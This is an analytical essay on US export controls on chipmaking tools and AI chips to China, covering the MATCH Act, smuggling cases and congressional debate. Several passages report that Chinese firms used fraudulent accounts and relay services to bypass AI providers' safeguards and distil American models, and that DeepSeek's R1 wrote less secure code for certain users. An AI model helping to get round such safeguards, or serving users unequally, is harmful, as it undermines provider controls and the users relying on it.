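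The committee's other main complaint was that American companies were losing sales to foreign ones. In 2024 the three American companies sold $786 million of equipment to Chinese companies that were on US restriction lists at the time. Tokyo Electron sold such companies $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion, together more than five times the American total. American rules did not apply to most of those foreign sales.

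American companies were also selling to China's chip programme, through customers that Washington had not yet listed. In the same report, the committee counted every customer that was on a list by February 2025, including those Washington had listed only after the sale, and the gap between allied and American companies almost disappeared. Such customers supplied 20% of worldwide revenue at two of the American companies and 19% at ASML and Tokyo Electron. The committee says that about $900 million of Lam's sales moved away from listed customers between 2023 and 2024, while $2 billion went to other Chinese buyers that were taking over the same role.

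Washington had also licensed some of the trade. One equipment maker applied 196 times between 2021 and 2024 to supply SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, or its restricted affiliates. The Commerce Department approved 110 applications and denied 22. The committee thought the approved items were very likely not the most advanced. Still, the Dutch and Japanese could reasonably point to these approvals when Washington asks them to refuse the same customer.

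The committee concluded that lists of companies do not work well and that controls should cover all of China. Its own data support this, because Chinese buyers can set up new companies faster than officials can list them. But its proposals go well beyond the NSCAI's. The committee wanted controls on any equipment that can handle 300-millimetre silicon wafers, the standard size for advanced and mid-range chips. These controls would affect factories making chips up to 40 nanometres, which go into cars, appliances and weapons. The committee also wanted allies to stop servicing machines in advanced Chinese factories, with limited exceptions.

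The committee recommended using both "incentives and leverage" to align the Netherlands and Japan with American export controls. It suggested lower tariffs and joint investment, and said that any trade deal with Japan or the EU should include limits on sales to China. If diplomacy failed, it wanted the Commerce Department to use the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to foreign goods. Almost every complex chipmaking machine contains a chip made with American technology, so the rule can cover it. The Commerce Department had exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, from the relevant version of the rule, but it could apply the rule to their companies by narrowing the exemption.

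### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would make that fallback mandatory. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, it would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. The Netherlands and Japan would still write their own rules, but those rules would have to include the American restrictions.

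China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025. In October 2026, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* put the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. Dutch ministers had already been lobbying for months. In June they made their second trip to Washington in a short period, and the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, left his meeting "mainly irritated", according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026).

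The Dutch government objects to the bill on grounds of authority and scope. Its foreign ministry said in November that each country sets its own export rules and that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners". Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the bill went "too far", particularly because it covers technologies that cannot make AI chips, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026). Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency with an obvious interest in a quarrel between allies, but these remarks are consistent with the ministry's earlier statement.

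The objection about scope is serious, because a government can accept the case for keeping advanced AI chips from China without accepting a case for holding back China's production of ordinary chips. The committee has reasons for going further, since weapons also use older chips and factories can divert equipment they bought for ordinary production. But these reasons concern China's military and its whole chip industry, and a Dutch minister who agreed to controls on AI can fairly ask to discuss them separately.

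The two sides also disagree about whether wider controls would work. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. The committee had already disputed this argument, saying that China set out to make its own lithography machines in 2015, well before the broad controls, and that its toolmakers may already have as much state money as they can use. It also argued that toolmakers learn by working with chip factories, so having fewer factories would slow their learning, and that a broad ban would force China to replace every kind of machine at once.

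The committee is right that controls did not create China's ambition, but a ban would give Chinese toolmakers a home market without foreign competitors. Their share of that market rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023, though they were growing both before and after the broad controls, so the rise doesn't establish whether the controls helped them. ASML also has an interest in keeping its customers, and the committee openly counts a more level playing field for American companies as an added benefit of its plan.

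### Countries to be won over

SCSP's 2022 chapter gives a different role to "swing states", its name for countries that do not want to be tied to either American or Chinese technology. SCSP thought their choices "could tip the scales". It was concerned that Chinese companies sell networks, cloud services, payment systems and surveillance tools as a bundle with state financing, through the Digital Silk Road programme. At least 16 countries had signed formal agreements to cooperate in it.

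SCSP proposed a rival bundle that would combine the strengths of several allies, such as one country's cloud services and another's 5G equipment. It argued that where American companies do not lead, Washington should prefer that contracts go to an ally's company rather than a Chinese one, and that allies should do the same for American companies. This is a concession for an American organisation, and it also requires governments to accept losing business to their allies. SCSP admitted that allies have always competed commercially.

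The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) conceded that much of the world it hoped to persuade does not see technology as part of a strategic contest, and that "many nations see little distinction" between an American-led order and a Chinese-led one. They choose based on national interest and cost. SCSP therefore advised Washington to tone down its talk of democracy, which colonial history had tainted in many countries, and to offer better products.

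That advice is sensible, but SCSP also assumed that part of the problem was ignorance. It said the contest "remains poorly understood around the world" and that the United States needed to explain the risks of depending on China. Some governments may understand those risks and still prefer to buy from both sides. SCSP itself said they want cheap, effective technology and freedom of action, and having two suppliers gives them more of both.

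SCSP worries about dependence on China partly because digital platforms are hard to leave once a country has adopted them. That is also true of American platforms. SCSP would reply that companies in democracies answer to the rule of law, while Chinese companies answer to autocrats. That difference is real, but Washington's threat to override Dutch export law makes it less reassuring to governments such as Indonesia's or Brazil's.

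In a July 2025 executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, Trump told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications for foreign buyers. Federal lenders would help to finance the packages the department selected. Much of this resembles SCSP's 2022 proposal for a centre in the State or Commerce Department to put together bids, and for wider powers for the Export-Import Bank and the government's development-finance agency.

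The order aims to spread AI of American origin, whereas SCSP wanted the government to promote allied technology bundles and to loosen the definition of "made in America" so that it would count American intellectual property inside allied products. If Mistral, a French AI company, beat a Chinese rival to a contract in Africa, that would be a success by SCSP's standard but would more naturally count as a lost sale under the order.

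Buyers make the final decision in this role, and they are often not governments. A company can download a Chinese open-weight model for free, without any government decision. Export finance can help with data centres and networks, but it is hard to see how it would compete with a free download.

### Duties without a say

Critics of the American approach can fairly say that it gives allies duties without a say in setting them. The complaint is strongest for chipmaking equipment, where the MATCH Act would set a deadline for Dutch and Japanese officials without giving them a vote, and weakest for joint research, which an ally can decline. American tariffs make the problem worse. Trump imposed them on Japanese and European goods in 2025, and the House China committee then proposed lower tariffs as a reward for tighter export controls. An ally could easily see this as having to make concessions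 to ease a penalty that Washington had created. The proposal also fits badly with SCSP's advice to put partnership ahead of commercial rivalry.

SCSP replies that neither the United States nor any ally can compete with China at scale alone. The case for acting together is even stronger for equipment, because one country that keeps selling can undo the others' restraint. The committee's leaders also made a fair point in private letters to the Dutch and Japanese governments in October 2024, warning that controls lose their effect if they take a year or more to update. The rush to buy the NXT:1980i shows how quickly buyers adapt.

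The argument from scale supports cooperation, but it does not show that Washington should have the final say. If the United States cannot compete alone, it also needs the Netherlands, where ASML makes chipmaking machines that no American company can supply. During the Cold War, Western governments decided together what to keep from the Soviet bloc through CoCom, a committee that required unanimity and was often slow and quarrelsome. A modern version with firm deadlines might meet much of the House committee's concern about speed and still give allies a vote, though it would probably produce narrower controls than the House committee wants.

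For now the Netherlands is organising against the bill. Sjoerdsma said he felt supported by large EU countries and the EU's trade commissioner, according to Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma voelt steun vanuit Brussel voor verzet Match Act* (2026) ("Sjoerdsma feels support from Brussels for resistance to the Match Act"). The Dutch parliament warned American lawmakers in a letter that they risked undermining the technological advantage they wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). The prime minister, Rob Jetten, had called the restrictions "extremely unwise", and in early December he announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

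If the bill passes anyway, the Dutch government plans to ask Washington not to enforce it. It also plans to work with the EU to limit the bill's effects, possibly through countermeasures. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026) relayed this from Reuters in the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. The bill is meant to align the allies against China, but it could lead to a trade dispute between the United States and the EU.

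## How the House China committee argues for denying China chips and models

Besides chipmaking equipment, the House China committee wants to deny Chinese companies finished AI chips, the use of such chips in data centres abroad, and the outputs of American models. It reasons that Chinese AI depends on American technology, which Chinese companies buy, smuggle or copy, so the United States can preserve its lead by cutting off that access.

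### The case against DeepSeek

The House Select Committee on China first made this argument about DeepSeek, a company that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that worked through hard problems almost as well as the best American ones. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, many people called it a Sputnik moment. The committee responded on 16 April with *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), which presented four findings.

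The first finding was that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China. Its privacy policy confirms this, and the data includes chat histories and typing patterns. Researchers at Feroot Security also found that the code of DeepSeek's login page has links to China Mobile, a state-owned carrier that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. The House Select Committee on China conceded that "the extent of data transmission remains unconfirmed", yet called the website and app a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering. The finding doesn't apply to the model itself, since people can run R1 on their own computers without sending DeepSeek anything.

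The second finding, on censorship, has better support. The committee cited a test by Promptfoo, a company that checks AI software, in which DeepSeek suppressed or altered 85% of its answers on subjects the Communist Party considers sensitive. Chinese rules require AI output to reflect "core socialist values". In a later letter to the Commerce Department, the committee added a test by the security company CrowdStrike, in which DeepSeek's R1 model wrote less secure code for certain users. CrowdStrike could not establish why. The committee took the result as proof that the model treats the Party's enemies differently, which is more than the test showed.

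Third, the committee judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used distillation to build R1. The evidence came from American AI companies, which told the committee that DeepSeek staff had used aliases to buy dozens of accounts. OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, and had used those models to grade answers and filter training data. It also reported finding its models' phrasing in R1. The committee called the distillation "unlawful" in its summary but only "potential" and "unauthorized" in the heading of the detailed finding. The rule it quoted was from OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid customers from using its models' outputs to build competing models.

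The fourth finding concerned DeepSeek's Nvidia chips, tens of thousands of which the committee described as "currently restricted". The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to at least 60,000: 30,000 H20s and 10,000 each of the A100, H800 and H100. But Nvidia had designed the H20 and H800 to comply with the rules in force when it sold them, and it could sell the A100 to China until 2022. On these figures, only the 10,000 H100s point clearly to smuggling. For most of the others, the committee is in effect objecting that the rules were too weak.

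The committee suspected that some chips came through Singapore. Singapore accounted for a large share of Nvidia's sales, although chips shipped there brought in less than 2% of Nvidia's revenue. That gap is a good reason to investigate, but companies often pay through Singapore for goods they use elsewhere. The committee's leaders asked Nvidia about customers in 11 Asian countries who had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020, according to Claims Journal (2025).

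*DeepSeek Unmasked* opens with a quotation from an unnamed American AI executive, who said the American lead was "closer to three months" than the 18 months some in the industry had claimed. The committee gave no calculation of its own to support the figure.

The committee's recommendations went well beyond DeepSeek. It wanted a larger budget for the Bureau of Industry and Security, export controls on the H20 chip, rewards for whistleblowers, and chips that can verify their own location. It also wanted federal agencies to stop buying Chinese models, and the government to prepare for "strategic surprise", in which an adversary suddenly gains a decisive AI capability. Agencies would track the researchers, data centres, energy projects and smuggling networks behind China's progress towards AGI, include AI in war games, and draw up contingency plans.

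This is probably the soundest part of the report, because the plans would be useful even if the controls failed. But it fits awkwardly with the rest. The committee spent three findings arguing that DeepSeek was a product of theft, American chips and the Party, then wrote in this part that China "remains capable of rapidly innovating" despite American efforts.

### From one company to a whole industry

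A year later, the committee's *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026) extended the argument to all of Chinese AI. The committee concluded that without foreign equipment, chips, memory and model capabilities, China "could not field a competitive AI industry". It used "steal" broadly, for both plain crimes and conduct that existing law does not clearly cover.

Some of the trade is legal. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, case by case rather than refusing them by default. The rule capped volumes and required customer checks and testing in the United States. Beijing then approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and the committee cited reports that more than 400,000 chips could follow. It argued that these sales would help China's best models keep up, and would use scarce memory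 and packaging capacity that American companies needed. But *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the licensed chips were still not shipping.

Chinese companies can also use advanced chips through cloud services. Export controls govern where a chip goes, but a Chinese company can rent the same chip in Malaysia over the internet. The committee cited reports that ByteDance was using Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 of Nvidia's advanced B200 chips there, and that Alibaba had trained its Qwen models in Southeast Asia. It wants remote use to require a licence, as an export does. The rules do have this gap, but renting is less worrying than smuggling in one way, because the chips stay outside China, where a provider can cut the customer off.

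Smugglers usually hide the buyer behind a front company and ship through a third country. Prosecutors charged four people with using a Tampa real-estate company to send Nvidia chips through Malaysia and Thailand. In another case, warehouse workers relabelled chips with an invented brand name and declared them as adapters. The largest case, from March 2026, involves a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and $2.5 billion of servers. Prosecutors allege that the defendants used dummy servers to fool auditors. Moolenaar (2026) says in *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* that the case would be the biggest export-control violation in American history.

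Epoch AI, a research group, estimated with 90% confidence that smugglers had brought China computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. Its median estimate was 660,000, or roughly 3% of the world's total. At the top of the range, most of China's AI computing power would have been smuggled in. The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected, but even the low end would matter to Chinese developers. The routes also remain open. In September, C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced restricted chips through universities and Southeast Asia.

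The committee had more evidence of copying than it did in 2025. Anthropic had reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The committee also described the market that makes such copying possible. Chinese resellers run "relay" software that passes requests to American models through other people's accounts, and one advertises distillation as a use.

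The committee went too far when it inferred that everything passing through these relays is accessible to the Chinese state because the traffic runs over China Telecom and China Unicom. The same reasoning would apply to much ordinary internet traffic in China, and a carrier cannot normally read encrypted messages. The relay operators are the more obvious risk.

The committee wants the government to treat such copying as industrial espionage and to consider adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to named organisations. Zhipu has been on that list since January 2025 and is still one of China's leading AI companies, so listing the others might achieve little on its own.

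### Two witnesses on the same evidence

The committee held a hearing on the day it published the report. Yusuf Mahmood, director of AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, largely supported the report's account. Kyle Chan, by then at the Brookings Institution, accepted much of the evidence but drew a different conclusion.

Mahmood (2026) wrote in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* that China's models had stayed about seven months behind America's. He thought independent innovation was very unlikely to produce such a steady gap, whereas distillation naturally would. But a steady shortage of chips could also produce one, as could the time it takes to learn from published research. Mahmood also described Chinese AI as "largely founded" on distillation, but that seems difficult to know without knowing how much distillation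 speeds it up, which he conceded is hard to estimate.

Chan called the distillation campaigns serious but said they could improve a model only to a limited extent. He pointed to original work that Chinese companies had published, including DeepSeek's sparse attention, a design that reduces the computing power and memory a model needs. He thought Chinese developers had stayed close through efficiency, smuggling, overseas computing and distillation.

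Chan and Mahmood also proposed different remedies. Chan wanted selective export controls but thought most of the effort should go into American energy supply, open models and computing power for university researchers. He also proposed common safety protocols with China, since criminals could combine American and Chinese models. Mahmood wanted an anti-distillation task force, security standards for AI companies and mock break-ins run by the National Security Agency.

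Khanna asked whether distillation was the most serious threat. Chan replied that access to computing power was "up there" too, while Mahmood warned that the United States could not protect its model weights if China decided to steal them, according to the House Select Committee on China Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (2026). If Mahmood is right, one of the largest weaknesses is American companies' own security. A thief with the weights would have the whole model, and the committee's chip bills would not prevent the theft.

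The third witness, Dmitri Alperovitch of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, compared supplying advanced chips to "selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race", according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026). He also argued that Chinese developers need American chips to train on what they extract from American models, so blocking access to either makes the other less valuable.

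### How much does copying explain?

There is now good evidence that Chinese companies copy American models on a large scale. In 2025 the public evidence was little more than claims by OpenAI, a competitor that stood to gain from restrictions. Anthropic and Google have since reported similar campaigns against their own models. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

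Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents and found military-linked researchers distilling American models, according to TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems*. The resulting models are small enough to run on modest local hardware. This supports the committee's worry about the Chinese military, but chip controls do little to stop anyone from running a small model.

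The evidence that copying is the main reason for China's progress is much weaker. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report from November 2026, cites one unnamed US official who said Washington regarded distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare similar models trained with and without the copied data, rather than count fraudulent accounts. The Chinese companies that could make this comparison have no reason to publish the results.

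Mahmood also noted that DeepSeek's V3, the model underneath R1, often identified itself as ChatGPT. V3 may have learned to do this through distillation, or from the large amount of ChatGPT-written text on the web. Even for MiniMax's campaign, which accounted for over 13 million of Anthropic's 16 million exchanges, it is easier to count the messages than to estimate how many months of progress they produced.

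Developers commonly distil models, and doing so is not in itself illegal. The committee has asked Congress to define "adversarial distillation" as a controlled transfer of technology, which suggests that current law does not clearly cover it. The committee's draft definition would include breaking a company's terms of service, which would let private companies decide, through their contracts, what counts as a national-security violation.

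### Slower now, more self-reliant later

Chan told the committee that controls had slowed Chinese AI in the near term but might speed up China's chip industry in the long run. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese companies had 41%. Huawei was expected to make 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and Chinese developers were adapting their software to domestic hardware.

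As with chipmaking equipment, the committee replied that China would pursue self-reliance whatever Washington sold it, and asked why America should supply what China could not yet make for itself. An official of China's semiconductor association had said that the purpose of importing was "to catch up better". The committee also cited an estimate that China would make enough high-bandwidth memory in 2026 for only 275,000 of Huawei's older 910C chips. That is hard to reconcile with Chan's figure for the 950PR unless Huawei has large stocks of foreign memory or its new chip needs less. The number of chips Huawei plans to make may also differ from the number it finishes.

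Neither side has shown what would have happened without controls. Losing a supplier gives companies a strong reason to buy domestic chips they would otherwise have avoided. The committee reports in its footnotes that the domestic share of chipmaking equipment used in China rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. But *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, says the controls have left China with a "large and growing deficit" in computing power.

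The choice depends partly on timing. Slowing China now could be worth a stronger Huawei in the 2030s if the next few years of AI matter most. That trade looks much worse if AI's benefits come mainly from decades of gradual adoption, and the committee never says which it expects.

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's first recommendation to Congress was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI, which would try to outbuild China rather than deny it technology. Its March 2026 paper on China's open models, *Two Loops*, was about adoption instead. Chip controls might slow the next Chinese model, but they cannot stop companies from using one they have already downloaded. The House committee's proposed ban on Chinese models in federal agencies would leave private companies free to use them.

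### The bills and the quarrel over chip sales

Besides the MATCH Act on equipment, the committee has promoted these bills:

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Require licences for advanced AI chips going to countries of concern |
| SCALE Act | Limit chip exports according to what China can already make at scale |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Bureau of Industry and Security control cloud access as it controls exports |
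| Chip Security Act | Require exported chips to have security features that help detect diversion |
| STOP Shells Act | Extend controls to subsidiaries that blacklisted companies majority-own |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Keep AI from China and other adversaries out of federal agencies |

The committee's leaders presented the Chip Security Act and the No Adversarial AI Act at a June 2025 hearing, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on China, 2025). The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, and its Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act that month. The Senate has been slower, and as of June 2026 its Banking Committee had yet to take up the export-control package for amendments and a vote, according to *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026). Bills that do not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse,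 and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Several of the bills would restrict a Republican president's policy. Trump decided in December 2025 to allow H200 sales, and Moolenaar criticised the decision. His committee's April report was more tactful. It criticised the Biden administration by name for weak equipment controls but mentioned Trump's H200 decision only in a footnote. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, was blunter, warning that the sales would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). In November, Scissors and Wong accused Washington of "aggressively protecting loopholes" while claiming to want to win the AI race (*The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, 2026).

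The committee's Democrats have changed direction under Khanna. Krishnamoorthi had co-sponsored a bill to block the H200 sales. In February 2026 Khanna said he opposed selling China Nvidia's newest chips but was "fine" with older ones once America had a lead of two or three years, as Nellis reported for Reuters. He did not go as far as endorsing Trump's decision. His example was chips for refrigerators and dishwashers, which fits the H200 poorly because it is a data-centre processor. Moolenaar answered that Chinese companies train models on American chips and then give them to the military.

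Khanna's rule and the SCALE Act would both let the limit on chip exports to China change over time. Khanna's rule would set the limit relative to the best American chip, to protect the American lead, so the H200, released in 2024, would soon qualify for export if it did not already. The SCALE Act would set it relative to what China can produce in quantity, to avoid filling a shortage there. The committee rates Huawei's leading chip as roughly equal to the H100, the H200's predecessor.

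Some Democrats on the committee are less flexible than Khanna. Before Xi's visit in September, Jill Tokuda of Hawaii led House Democrats in urging Trump to make no concessions on advanced chips, according to Maui Now's *Tokuda urges President Trump to protect America's AI advantage* (2026). Khanna has criticised the administration on other grounds, asking in August why the government's AI testing centre had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, according to the House Select Committee on China Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026).

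Khanna differs more with Moolenaar over what to ask of China. On 23 September he held a virtual hearing on a binding, verifiable agreement between the United States and China on catastrophic AI risks, and then began pressing leading Chinese AI companies, according to the House Select Committee on China Democrats' *Press Releases*. Such an agreement would need Beijing's cooperation. Denying China chips might make that cooperation harder to get, or might give Washington something to trade for it.

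Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. If the House renews the committee, a Democrat will decide whom it investigates and what its hearings cover. Under Khanna, the committee would probably spend more time on an agreement with Beijing and might tolerate some sales of older chips. But Tokuda's letter suggests that many Democrats would resist those sales.
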